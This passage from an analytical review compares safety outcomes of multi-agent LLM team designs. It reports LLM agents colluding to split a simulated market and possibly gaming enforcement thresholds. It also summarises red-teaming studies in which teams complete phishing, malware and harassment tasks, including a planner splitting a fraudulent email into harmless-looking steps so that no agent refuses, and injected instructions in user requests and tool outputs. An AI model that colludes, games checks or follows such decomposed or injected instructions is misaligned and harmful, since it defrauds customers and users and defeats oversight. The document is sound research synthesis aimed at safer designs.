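A rule can also fail while it is still in the agent's context. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Institutional AI*, using a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by an LLM agent, could make the same two products. They couldn't message each other, but they could see past quantities, prices and profits. Both could profit if each focused on a different product, which would give each firm a near-monopoly and harm customers.

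The experiment compared three conditions, with 90 runs in each. In the first, the agents were told only to maximise profit. In the second, their prompt also prohibited collusion and dividing up the market. In the third, a program without a language model monitored the firms' output and market shares, and imposed warnings, fines and suspensions. Fines rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the market departed from the outcome they calculated for firms competing independently.

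| Outcome | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs with severe collusion (grade 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion (grade 3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The enforced rules reduced the average grade in all six pairings of three lightweight models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The written prohibition had no consistent effect. When GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, the average grade was 3.60 with the prohibition and 2.93 without it.

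The effect is large, but the experiment doesn't show that the penalties alone produced it. Firms under the enforced rules also received a notice every round with their current status and advice to spread production across both products, and no group received those notices without the fines. The program also based its penalties partly on market shares and specialisation, the same two things the grades measure. Firms that learned to stay within those limits would look competitive even if they had found another way to keep prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to exploit fixed thresholds.

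Penalties also work differently from a payment check. The payment tool makes a forbidden action impossible, whereas the market program lets it happen and then makes it expensive. For that to deter a firm that cares only about profit, the expected penalty must at least match the gain:

*p* × *S* ≥ Δπ

Here *p* is the chance that collusion triggers a penalty, *S* is the cost of that penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns an extra 500 dollars and the program catches it half the time, the penalty has to cost at least 1,000 dollars. The program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, which is tolerable when a firm can change course in the next round. But acting afterward doesn't help once a payment has gone to a thief, and a fine has little effect on an executor that has no profits to lose, so irreversible actions have to be checked beforehand.

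### What a component promises, and on what conditions

Both kinds of limit depend on conditions that are easy to leave unstated. An assume-guarantee contract lists these conditions as an assumption *A* and specifies a guarantee *G* that the component will meet with at least a stated probability if *A* holds. For the payment tool, *G* might be that every payment has enough genuine approvals and stays within the budget. *A* would then include separate signing keys, an accurate balance and no other route to the bank. If somebody copies a key, *A* no longer holds and the guarantee no longer applies, even though the tool works as designed and its log looks normal.

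*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking such contracts so that each layer's guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption. The first layer checks a plan against the user's authority and the applicable policies. The second checks that current conditions fall within the range for which the system is certified. The third monitors the action as it happens. Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can replace the three because the necessary facts become available at different times. For example, a purchasing team can check the supplier's contract when it plans a payment, but the balance may change before it pays.

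If the three guarantees hold with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the probability that all of them hold is at least

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

or zero, if that is higher. With 99% for each layer, the result is at least 97%, and with 90% it is at least 70%. The formula covers the worst case, in which no two layers ever fail together, so it doesn't require their failures to be independent.

The probabilities are hard to obtain because they have to come from records of a particular system at work, and Bensalem and colleagues accept that anyone who replaces the model must estimate them again. The guarantees no longer apply outside the certified conditions. The proposal also covers only single agents. A team would need a further layer that traces the instructions in agents' messages back to an authorised person, which they leave as an open problem. For now, a contract is more useful to the purchasing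 team as a list of conditions to check than as a source of a reliable safety percentage.

### What carries over to a new environment

The mechanism for enforcing fixed limits is universal. The same program can verify signatures for a supplier payment, a hospital prescription or a change to a website. But the policy it applies depends on the environment. In the first purchasing setting, with forty unrelated invoices from known suppliers, two signatures and a spending limit may be enough. In the second, the program also needs the shared balance. In the third, it needs independent evidence of who owns the new bank account.

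Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues expect their ladder of warnings, fines and suspensions to transfer to auctions or online forums once somebody changes the signals that trigger it. They have not tested this, and a short calculation suggests that even a small change within the same kind of market could cause problems. Under their rules, a firm could earn relief from a fine only if market concentration, measured as the sum of the squared market shares, was at or below 0.65. For two firms, this sum runs from 0.5 for an equal split to 1 for a monopoly.

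In the market that their experiment was designed to replicate, the price of a product is 100 minus half of total output, and a unit costs one firm 40 dollars and the other 50. If the firms compete without colluding, each produces

*q* = 2(100 − 2*c* + *d*) / 3

where *c* is its own unit cost and *d* is its rival's. The cheaper firm makes about 46.7 units and the other 26.7, so concentration is 0.54 and the rule causes no difficulty. If the second firm's cost rises to 60 dollars, output becomes 53.3 and 13.3 units. The shares are then 80% and 20%, and concentration is 0.68. A fined firm could now compete honestly and still not qualify for relief, because the threshold belongs to the old market.

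Complete mediation similarly depends on someone first deciding which actions are consequential. Li and colleagues recommend strong checks only for critical steps, because checking everything would make a team too slow to use. A purchasing company may reasonably leave ordinary emails unchecked, but if its agents later start sending suppliers their payment details by email, a thief could profit from a false message without using the payment tool.

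An external limit protects better than an instruction or a supervisor's opinion when harm can only happen through a few known actions and a program can test the rule. A change to a supplier's bank account is harder to handle with a limit alone. The payment tool can hold the payment until somebody confirms the new details, but the company still needs a way to get the supplier's real phone number from the specialist that has the old contract to whoever calls the supplier.

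## The case for fitting the protocol to interdependence and uncertainty

Fixed limits don't specify which agents should share information, or when. According to the third view, that depends on the work. Agents handling forty unrelated invoices need little more than a common rule, but two specialists who spend from the same budget need to know about each other's approvals.

Fitting the protocol to interdependence and uncertainty applies contingency theory to software. The theory grew out of research on firms, hospitals and public agencies, some of which can run on fixed rules while others need constant discussion.

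### Rules, plans and mutual adjustment

James D. Thompson, in *Organizations in Action* (1967), distinguished pooled, sequential and reciprocal work and matched each to a way of coordinating it. People who do pooled work can follow common rules without talking to one another. Sequential work also needs a plan, so that each step is ready when the next begins. Reciprocal work needs mutual adjustment, in which people exchange information as they work and change what they are doing in response. Rules take the least communication and mutual adjustment the most, so an organisation trying to limit the effort of coordination will use mutual adjustment only where the work requires it.

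The same reasoning applies to who should work together. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists an order of priority in which organisations first group people whose work is reciprocal, then people whose work is sequential, and group by similarity only when neither applies. The purchasing team divides its work by similarity, with one specialist comparing documents and another looking up contracts. That suits forty unrelated invoices, but when invoices share a budget, a builder who followed Thompson would give all the approvals from that budget to one agent, or to two that can message each other directly.

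Van de Ven, Delbecq and Koenig tested related ideas in 1976 by comparing work units inside a large employment agency. *Coordinating Knowledge Work in Multi-Team Programs* (Dingsøyr, Moe and Seim, 2018) summarises their findings. Units with more uncertain work relied less on written plans and procedures, and more on direct contact between colleagues and on group meetings. Units with more interdependent work used more personal contact, especially one to one. Larger units used more written procedures and more hierarchy, but held no fewer meetings.

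These results describe how units coordinated, but they don't show that units that followed the pattern did better, let alone safer, work. Thompson's propositions have a similar limit, since they describe what organisations that act rationally will try to do.

Coordination also changes during a project. Dingsøyr, Moe and Seim studied a four-year programme in which up to 12 teams and 175 people built an office system for a Norwegian public department, and found that the teams changed their coordination practices over time. They chose the programme because practitioners regarded it as a success, so the study can't show that the changes caused the success. *Interdepartmental Interdependence and Coordination* (1995), a study of product development at 13 manufacturing operations, also found that coordination typically changes over a project's life. A protocol that fits an agent team's work early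 in a project may therefore not fit it later.

### Uncertainty as a demand for information

Galbraith's *Organization Design* (1974) explains why uncertainty should affect structure. Drawing on Herbert Simon's work on the limits of human cognition, Galbraith reasoned that people can settle in advance only what they can foresee. The more uncertain the task, the more decisions they have to make and information they have to process while doing it. An organisation can respond by reducing the amount of information it needs to process or by increasing its capacity to process it.

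Each response has a drawback in the shared budget example. The company could reduce the demand by splitting the 50,000 dollars into two budgets of 25,000, so that neither specialist needs to know what the other has approved. This prevents the overspend, but it also blocks both invoices, since each is for more than 25,000. A shared record of approvals would let the team pay one of them, but both specialists would then depend on the record being correct.

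Tushman and Nadler (1978), in *Information Processing as an Integrating Concept in Organizational Design*, brought these ideas together under the concept of fit, or congruence. A structure fits when its capacity to process information matches what the work demands. For an agent team, this amounts to a rule for choosing a protocol *p* in an environment *e*:

choose the cheapest *p* for which capacity(*p*) ≥ demand(*e*)

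If a protocol has too little capacity, the executor acts without something it needed to know. Too much capacity wastes money and may also give mistakes more ways to spread. Tushman and Nadler expected several structures to be feasible for a given organisation, so checking fit can rule out a bad protocol but may not identify the best one.

Daft and Lengel (1986) distinguish uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from equivocality, where the data allow conflicting interpretations. If a company lets its agents make "urgent repairs" without a purchase order, and they receive an invoice for replacing an old but working boiler, they can't look up whether the rule applies. Someone with the authority to interpret the rule has to decide. A team that responds to equivocality with more searches and messages may only become more confident in one interpretation.

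Some design choices may still be good in every environment. In *Information Processing Design Choices, Strategy, and Risk Management Performance*, Fairbank, Labianca and colleagues tested Galbraith's theory on American life and health insurers. Every firm benefited from using information technology to become more cost-effective, but other uses of it helped only when they matched the firm's strategy. By analogy, an agent team might always use signed approvals but vary who talks to whom to suit the environment.

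### Perrow's dilemma

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both tightly coupled and complex in their interactions will sooner or later have serious accidents. Tight coupling calls for central control, because one step follows another so quickly that there is little time to intervene. When interactions are complex, the parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw, and the people closest to the problem need local discretion because they are the first to see that something is odd. Perrow argued that no organisation can meet both demands, because it cannot be fully centralised and fully decentralised at once.

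A purchasing team could face a small version of this. If bank transfers are instant and irreversible, the company wants one strict check on every payment. It also wants any agent to be able to act when it notices details that together point to fraud, such as a supplier's odd new address, an unusual discount and a recent change of staff.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes how high-reliability theory answers Perrow. Its proponents studied organisations that had avoided major accidents for long periods, and found that these centralised their goals and safety culture while letting people on the spot make decisions. The purchasing team could copy part of this by having one tool check every payment and letting any agent put a payment on hold. This works because a delayed payment is usually harmless, whereas a team that controls a power grid may have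 no equally safe way to stop.

High-reliability organisations also depend on continuous training and a culture of vigilance, and even these organisations can deteriorate. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "practical drift", in which staff gradually depart from written procedures to work more efficiently. Nothing goes wrong until an emergency again requires close coordination that the staff are no longer ready for.

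### Earlier research on software agents

Computer scientists reached a similar conclusion about software agents well before LLMs. In 2004, Horling and Lesser surveyed the ways researchers had organised these agents, including hierarchies, teams and markets, and found that none suited every situation. Earlier, So and Durfee had studied how to design hierarchies of computational agents for particular tasks.

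A simple calculation shows why even a hierarchy has no single best shape. Suppose that 64 workers report up through layers of managers, each manager has *m* subordinates, and reading one report takes a minute. If every layer also adds a delay of *c* minutes, a result reaches the top after

*T* = (*m* + *c*) × log*ₘ* 64 minutes

With a one-minute delay, a hierarchy with four subordinates per manager takes 15 minutes and one with eight takes 18. If the delay rises to ten minutes, the hierarchy with eight becomes the faster one, at 36 minutes compared with 42, even though the workers and reports are the same.

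*Interactions between dynamic team composition and coordination* (Blanco-Fernández, Leitner and Rausch, 2024) varies interdependence directly in a simulation. Teams of three simulated people make twelve yes-or-no decisions, four each. The value of each decision also depends on three or five of the others. The subtasks are independent if those others all belong to the same person, but if they are spread across the team, one person's choices can lower the value of a colleague's.

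The simulation compared four ways to reach a joint solution:

- With no coordination, each person picks the option that looks best if the others repeat their last choice.
- In sequential mode, they choose in a fixed order and tell those who come later.
- In lateral mode, each brings two randomly chosen options to a meeting, which combines them into two joint proposals that any member can veto.
- In liaison mode, each brings two favourites instead, again with vetoes.

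The table shows average results for teams with stable membership, as a percentage of the best achievable result.

| Dependencies | No coordination | Sequential | Lateral | Liaison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three per decision, none between people | 93.4 | 93.4 | 91.6 | 84.3 |
| Three per decision, scattered at random | 79.7 | 80.9 | 83.2 | 74.7 |
| Five per decision, scattered at random | 76.4 | 78.4 | 81.6 | 72.5 |

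Lateral communication lowered performance by about two points when the subtasks were independent, but raised it by 3.5 and then 5.3 points as dependencies spread. Across the other patterns with dependencies between people, the best mode usually improved performance by 0.5 to 7.5 points. These results are in the direction Thompson's theory predicts, although the gains are modest.

The liaison mode did worst throughout, which suggests that not all communication is equally useful. Blanco-Fernández and colleagues attribute its poor results to too much stability. Members keep proposing their own favourites, and if someone vetoes both joint proposals, the team keeps its previous solution. The lateral mode allows the same vetoes, but random proposals lead the team to try more combinations.

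The simulated people are honest during team formation and care about their colleagues' results as well as their own, and nobody sends them false information. The experiment therefore supports the claim about interdependence for cooperative work. It doesn't vary uncertainty separately.

### Predictions for four kinds of work

The table below has four rows, one for each combination of low or high interdependence with low or high uncertainty. The entries are predictions that extend the theory from performance to safety, and they need testing before anyone relies on them.

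| Interdependence | Uncertainty | Predicted protocol | Typical hazard | Purchasing example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Agents work separately under the same rules | One bad rule or shared mistake repeats in every case | Forty unrelated invoices arrive from known suppliers |
| High | Low | One agent or program keeps a shared record and releases actions in order | Individually correct decisions break a joint limit, or the record is out of date | Two invoices, for 28,000 and 31,000 dollars, draw on a budget of 50,000 |
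| Low | High | One agent is responsible for the case, can consult outside sources and may stop to ask | The agent guesses, or mistakes other agents' reassurance for evidence | A known supplier appears to have changed banks |
| High | High | Agents with relevant facts message one another directly, and a central check controls irreversible actions | A false claim spreads before anyone checks it, or agents wait for one another indefinitely | The supplier owed 31,000 dollars offers 12,000 off for payment today into a new account |

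In the last example, the discount would reduce the two invoices to 47,000 dollars in total, so the budget would cover both. This gives the specialist who handles the other invoice an incentive to treat the offer as genuine. If a thief sent it, the company loses 19,000 dollars and still owes the real supplier. The agents need to exchange facts freely enough to find out whether the offer is genuine, but none of them should be able to make a payment just because a colleague is optimistic about it.

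Sequential work is moderately interdependent. When uncertainty is low, a planned order may be enough. When uncertainty is high, the executor needs a way to ask questions of the agent that prepared the recommendation, since otherwise it can only guess or refuse.

The table makes a claim that could turn out to be false. Let *V*(*p*, *e*) be the share of cases in which protocol *p* leads to a policy violation in environment *e*, and compare direct messaging with separate work:

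Δ(*e*) = *V*(direct messaging, *e*) − *V*(separate work, *e*)

If the theory is right, Δ should be zero or positive in the first row. In the last row, Δ should be negative and safe completions should not fall. A single protocol that did best on both measures in all four rows would count against the theory and support the view that every team should have the same structure. Experiments that vary interdependence or uncertainty can test these predictions.

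### How researchers apply the theory to LLM teams

In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) argue that engineers should borrow from organisation research but adapt it to the ways LLM agents differ from people. They ask for systems with internal fit, meaning that the parts benefit from working with one another, and external fit, meaning that the parts can process the information that the environment demands.

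They also define when an organisational principle *H* improves a system *S* over a baseline *H*₀:

E*ₜ*[*R*(*S*; *H*)] > E*ₜ*[*R*(*S*; *H*₀)]

Here E*ₜ* is the average over a chosen set of tasks, and *R* is a chosen measure of performance. Suppose *H* tells the specialists to share their approvals, and *H*₀ tells them to work alone. Sharing may not help with forty unrelated invoices but may help a lot with a shared budget. Which instruction works better can also depend on *R*, because a team that pays more invoices on time may also pay more forged ones.

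One of the paper's examples is medical diagnosis. A builder can give each agent a speciality, as in a hospital, and combine their opinions, or have each agent perform one step of a standard workflow. Specialist agents can debate a difficult case, whereas a workflow is more predictable, which makes errors easier to trace and rules easier to enforce. Theory written for hospitals doesn't fully settle the choice, because LLM agents may not act consistently within their roles over a long exchange. This is a position paper, and it reports no experiment comparing the two designs.

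Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Their framework lets a researcher separately vary the agents' roles, their coordination style and the algorithm that combines their work. It also lets the researcher give one agent final accountability. All of these are part of the coordination protocol in the broad sense.

They recommended combinations for different kinds of task, then tested some of them on public benchmarks. For arithmetic, they had recommended voting, which got 60% of the answers right, while debate and a method that makes a plan and then carries it out each got 90%. On questions that require facts from several documents, the planning method scored 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 for debate and 0.33 for voting. The best single model scored about the same as the best team on both tasks, with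 90% and 0.53.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the task and the models together determine which method performs best. Their figures support this less clearly than it seems, because the planning method had the best or joint-best score on all four benchmarks where they ran it, as one would expect if a single default were good enough. But with only ten questions per benchmark, the results are too limited to show which view is right.

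The experiments on accountability give stronger reason to distrust a universal design. Changing which agent was accountable affected the result only when the final output passed through that agent, and then only because a different model did the work. A title such as "accountable reviewer" may therefore have no effect unless the protocol gives the reviewer something to do. The best choice of accountable agent also differed between model families, so a builder who replaces the models may need to reconsider the roles too. The two-by-two table does not account for this.

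It is harder to find out more because suitable tests are lacking. In *Harder than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) distinguish technical from organisational difficulty. For example, working out an employee's service date after a merger takes simple arithmetic, but the facts may be spread across a handbook, a merger agreement and an outside administrator, and some may be confidential. Of 522 prominent AI benchmarks, only 118 (23%) were described as covering any of six organisational conditions, such as interdependence, divided authority or conflicting interests. Authority usually took the form of a written policy, and almost no benchmark involved work with colleagues. An agent's high score on a typical benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it can handle the situations in the lower rows of the two-by-two table.

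### Objections to carrying the theory over

Contingency theory explains performance better than it explains safety. Thompson expected organisations to arrange work so as to minimise coordination costs, but an arrangement that does this can be dangerous. In the 2024 simulation, the liaison mode performed poorly partly because a veto left the old solution in place. In a purchasing team, however, keeping the old solution may mean leaving an invoice unpaid, so a slow protocol that often withholds payment could prevent more fraud than a fast one. A builder can therefore learn little from the simulation's ranking of the four modes about which would make the fewest fraudulent payments.

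The theory also treats uncertainty mainly as missing information, whereas an attacker supplies information on purpose. Direct messages help specialists share a forged letter as much as they help them share the old phone number. Tushman and Nadler's concept of fit concerns how much information a structure can process, but a safe protocol also has to deal with whether the information is true and who benefits if the team believes it.

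Some of the theory's mechanisms work differently for LLM agents than for employees. Mutual adjustment helps when colleagues notice different things, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Thompson suggested that organisations judge mutually adjusting units by the confidence that other units express in them. If both specialists run on the same model, one may express confidence in the other only because it makes the same error. Thompson also expected people to avoid using their discretion when they thought an error would be serious. A person who fears losing their job may refuse to approve a suspicious transfer, but a builder can't assume that an LLM agent will hesitate for the same reason.

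An agent's forgetting has both drawbacks and benefits. An employee who narrowly avoided a fraud last month will probably remember it, while an agent may have no record of it unless the software stored one. But a company can give an agent a fresh history for each invoice, which keeps a false claim about one supplier from affecting the next invoice. It may therefore be easier to keep work separate with agents than with people, but harder to rely on mutual adjustment.

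The most damaging objection is that "fit" can explain any result after the fact. An analyst can attribute a supervised team's success to the task being highly interdependent, or its failure to the task being too uncertain for central control. Even the work on the forty invoices can be described as pooled across invoices or as sequential within each one. Chen and colleagues ran into a related problem. A plausible idea about how the best choice of accountable agent depended on the benchmark did not hold up across repeated runs and different models.

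Researchers can guard against this by classifying the task before running the team, using facts that don't depend on the outcome. They might count how many decisions change when another agent's decision changes, and how many facts the executor needs but can't get on its own. They should also name the rival protocol in advance and say how large a difference would matter.

In a live deployment, attackers can target the classification itself. Chen and colleagues built a router that chooses a method for each task based on features of the wording, such as the length of the request, the number of questions and certain keywords. In a simulated test, it chose correctly 82% of the time. They designed it to balance quality against cost, and did not test it against people trying to mislead it. If a purchasing company used a similar router to decide how much to check each invoice, the sender could influence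 that decision. A thief could word a change of bank account to read like a routine invoice, so the company should base the choice on facts the sender can't control, such as whether the account matches the one on file.

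## The case for testing every deployment

Choosing a protocol from facts that a sender can't control helps only if those facts predict which protocol will be safer. Hagag and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict this reliably yet. In their experiments, changing a model's protocol sometimes multiplied the share of harmful requests the model carried out, and a protocol that did well in one environment did badly in another. They conclude that builders need to test each system in the setting where it will run.

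### Thirteen ways to organise the same work

Hagag and colleagues presented the study at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They gave teams three existing sets of harmful tasks designed for single agents. In the browser environment, the 100 tasks involved abuses such as phishing and fraud on mock websites. In the coding environment, the 160 tasks involved writing malicious programs, with 20 for each of eight kinds of malware. In the desktop environment, where agents used a mouse and keyboard, the 44 tasks involved helping with harassment, forged identity documents and similar abuses.

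The attacker was always the user, who could write a request but couldn't alter the models or the software. No agent's prompt contained safety instructions, so any refusal came from the model's own training. The thirteen configurations were:

- One agent had all the tools.
- A planner worked with one executor, and gave it an outline, a detailed plan or one step at a time (three configurations).
- A planner directed two, three or four specialists in a star, each with only some of the tools (three configurations).
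- Four specialists worked without a planner, in a chain or a mesh (two configurations).
- The agents in the four-specialist star and in the mesh could also read their own earlier reasoning, or everything that all the agents had done (four configurations).

A language model sorted each run into one of the four outcomes, from refusal during planning to completion of the harmful task. Two researchers reviewed the doubtful cases and corrected 15 scoring errors. They then checked a tenth of the remaining logs and corrected the 7% of scores they disagreed with, but some errors probably remain in the logs they didn't check.

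### Results with GPT-4o

The main model was GPT-4o. The table gives its harmful-task completion for the nine configurations without extra memory.

| Configuration | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Planner and one executor, outline | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Planner and one executor, detailed plan | 5.0% | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| Planner and one executor, step by step | 3.0% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
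| Star, two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Star, three specialists | 27.0% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| Star, four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain, four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The chain's completion rate for harmful tasks was 15 percentage points lower than the four-specialist star's in the browser, but 25 points higher in coding. If each task counts as an independent trial, the 95% margins of error on these differences are about 12 and 10 points, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

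The desktop results are much less certain. The single agent completed two of the 44 harmful tasks and the chain completed seven. If the two were equally safe, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time. In coding, the star completed 28 harmful tasks and the mesh completed 33, which is also too close to show which is safer.

Teams had higher harmful-task completion than a single agent in 27 of 36 comparisons, counting the four configurations with extra memory. All nine exceptions were in the browser or on the desktop.

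Some of the exceptions point to a possible default. A team in which a planner gave one executor an outline was the safest in coding, tied for safest on the desktop and came within two points of the safest in the browser. It was less safe with other models. With Qwen3-VL in the browser, it completed 21% of harmful tasks, compared with 11% for a team whose planner gave one step at a time and 9% for a single agent.

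Dividing the work also changed when agents refused. In the browser, the single agent refused 75% of harmful requests during planning. With a planner and one executor, the share rose to 82–94%, but with several specialists it fell to 40–45%. In coding, every division of the work reduced refusals during planning, from 84% for the single agent to as little as 8% for the chain. Executors and specialists partly offset this by refusing up to 39% of requests later.

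Adding specialists didn't always increase the danger. In coding, harmful-task completion fell steadily as the number of specialists rose from two to four. Hagag and colleagues call this the opposite of the browser trend, although the browser figure was also lower with four specialists than with two. They suggest that how a builder divides the tools matters as well as the number of agents. In the four-specialist browser team, each specialist could perform one kind of action, whereas several of the coding specialists could run Python programs.

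On the desktop, which design looks safer depends on whether partial harm counts. The four-specialist star completed twice as many harmful tasks as the single agent, but it took some harmful action in 15.9% of cases, compared with 22.7% for the single agent. A company that worries mostly about completed fraud and one that worries about any unauthorised change could therefore prefer different designs. In coding, the chain did worse than the single agent on both measures, taking some harmful action in 65.6% of cases, compared with 13.2%.

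### Memory and other models

Shared memory could help agents either recognise a harmful plan from one another's actions or carry it out. In the experiments, its effect depended on the environment and the topology.

| GPT-4o team | Private memory | Own reasoning | Shared memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browser, star | 31.0% | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Browser, mesh | 7.0% | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| Coding, star | 17.5% | 21.2% | 23.8% |
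| Coding, mesh | 20.6% | 19.4% | 15.0% |
| Desktop, star | 9.1% | 13.6% | 9.1% |
| Desktop, mesh | 13.6% | 15.9% | 18.2% |

Hagag and colleagues count one improvement, two deteriorations and three cases with no effect. Counting only by whether the last column is higher or lower than the first gives one improvement, four deteriorations and one tie. The counts differ because the browser teams with shared memory completed only one or two more tasks out of 100, which they treat as no effect. Even the deterioration in the desktop mesh is only two more tasks, so the results give little support to any general rule about memory.

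The choice of model often made more difference than the protocol. Hagag and colleagues ran six models in the browser, with these results for harmful-task completion:

| Model | Single agent | Star, two specialists | Star, four specialists | Chain | Mesh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 7% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
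| GPT-4o | 10% | 38% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 40% | 37% | 21% | 20% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 42% | 35% | 26% | 36% |

GPT-5.4 stayed at 3% or less in all thirteen browser configurations. Moving from a star to a mesh topology cut harmful-task completion by 24 points with GPT-4o but made almost no difference with Llama 70B. A company that tested a protocol with one model can't assume the benefit will remain after it switches to another.

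The same model could also be safer in one environment than in another. GPT-5.4 completed at most 1.2% of harmful coding tasks, but from 6.8% to 15.9% of harmful desktop tasks. As a single agent, it completed 11.4% of the harmful desktop tasks, compared with 4.5% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o may sometimes have failed to do harm because it couldn't operate the software. It completed only 2% of ordinary desktop tasks, while GPT-5.4 completed 42%.

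### Whether the agents can see the purpose

Hagag and colleagues suggest that the results depend largely on how much of the original request each agent can see. In one browser task, a user wanted to trick someone into revealing confidential information. A GPT-4o agent working alone refused. In the star, the planner divided the job into filling in the address, the subject and the message, then pressing send. Each specialist carried out its step, no agent refused, and the team sent the fraudulent email.

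The specialists in the star were at a disadvantage because the software gave them a fresh history for every instruction, so they saw the original request only if the planner copied it in. In the mesh, each agent could see the whole goal and refuse on its own. In the coding chain, work passed through design, coding, review and testing, so a malicious program could reach the later agents looking like an ordinary specification.

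This explanation is plausible, but other results from the same study show that it is incomplete. The planner in the browser star saw the full request, as the single agent did, yet the team refused during planning in only 45% of cases, compared with 75% for the single agent. Something other than missing information must have made the planner less likely to refuse. The planner was prompted to decide which specialist to use next, which may have led it to treat the request as work to assign.

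Agents in the coding mesh could see the complete objective, but the team refused during planning in only 33% of cases, compared with 84% for the single agent. Giving agents in the browser star the full history of actions and reasoning didn't make the team safer either, although that history should have revealed much of the plan.

The comparison between topologies also changes several things at once. The star had five agents, including a planner, while the chain and mesh had four agents and no planner. The tasks and tools differed between environments too. A direct test would add the original request to every specialist's instruction and leave everything else the same, but none of the thirteen configurations did this.

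### Evidence from other teams and attacks

Two earlier studies also found that the safest design changes with the setting. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of GPT-4o agents built with existing software packages. The central teams had an orchestrator, while agents in the decentralised teams coordinated directly with each other. The table gives the share of attacks that fully succeeded.

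| System | Risky code | Malicious instruction added to a harmless request | Harmful web tasks | Explicitly harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 62.5% | 81.5% | 46.0% | 57.3% |
| Magentic-One, central | 83.7% | 92.5% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| LangGraph, central | 52.8% | 75.6% | 16.8% | 19.0% |
| LangGraph, decentralised | 24.5% | 84.0% | 17.6% | 27.6% |
| Swarm, decentralised | 73.0% | 99.0% | 15.9% | 65.9% |

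The table omits a fifth team, built with OpenAI's software, because it has no result for the web tasks and its reported outcomes for explicitly harmful requests add up to 113%.

Swarm had the lowest share of successful attacks on the web tasks and the highest on two of the other sets. This supports Hagag and colleagues' claim that a ranking from one setting may not apply in another. But the central LangGraph team did better than the single agent on all four sets, which weakens the idea that dividing work usually makes an attack easier. Some well-built team could still be a reasonable default, even if it isn't the safest choice everywhere.

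Two teams with the same topology could differ widely in how well they resisted attacks. On risky code, attacks succeeded 31 points more often against Magentic-One than against the central LangGraph team. Arora and colleagues traced some of the differences to details that a diagram of message routes wouldn't show. When Magentic-One's planner failed to produce a plan, for example, the rest of the team got no instruction to stop. In LangGraph, a specialist sometimes refused a job, and the orchestrator gave it to another specialist that completed it.

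Arora and colleagues also argue that narrow instructions hide harmful goals from agents. In Magentic-One, a web agent might be told to click a button but not why. No Magentic-One agent refused in 66% of the harmful web tasks, compared with 30% for the central LangGraph team. However, Magentic-One completed fewer of these tasks than the single agent did. Narrow instructions may hide a harmful purpose and make a long task harder to finish, so their net effect can vary.

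Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) varied the kind of attack in *TAMAS*, a benchmark of 300 adversarial cases across education, finance, healthcare, law and news, with a team of four agents for each field. The six kinds of attack include false claims of authority and agents that deliberately sabotage the team. The table compares two other kinds, a malicious instruction in the user's request and one hidden in a tool's output, for two of the ten models tested. Each figure is the share of 50 attacks that succeeded.

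| Model and location of the attack | Central orchestrator | Agents take fixed turns | Agents choose who goes next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, user's request | 78% | 92% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, tool's output | 8% | 50% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, user's request | 94% | 40% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, tool's output | 14% | 30% | 26% |

With Gemini, the central team was the most vulnerable to instructions in the request and the least vulnerable to instructions in a tool's output. With GPT-4o, it was the least vulnerable to both. A company that used Gemini and tested only attacks through a tool's output would have had reason to choose the central team, and would then have been more exposed to attacks through the request.

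Changing the software could also reverse the ranking. Kavathekar and colleagues gave each team a safety score from 0 to 100, which rises with refusals and falls when attacks succeed. With Llama 3.1 8B, a central team built in the AutoGen package scored 32 and a fixed-turn team scored 14. In another package, CrewAI, the central team scored 77 and the fixed-turn team 91. These figures are evidence that the best protocol depends on the attack, the model and the software. Because they combine the five fields, they are not evidence that it depends on the field of work.

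### Why ordinary tests missed the danger

Most companies test whether a team can do its job before they use it. In Hagag and colleagues' experiments, that test would have revealed little about the risk of misuse. The GPT-4o specialists in the browser star completed 95–98% of ordinary tasks, compared with 93% for the single agent, but they completed about three to four times as many harmful tasks as it did. In coding, the chain completed 56% of ordinary tasks and the single agent 58%, but the chain completed more than four times as many harmful tasks.

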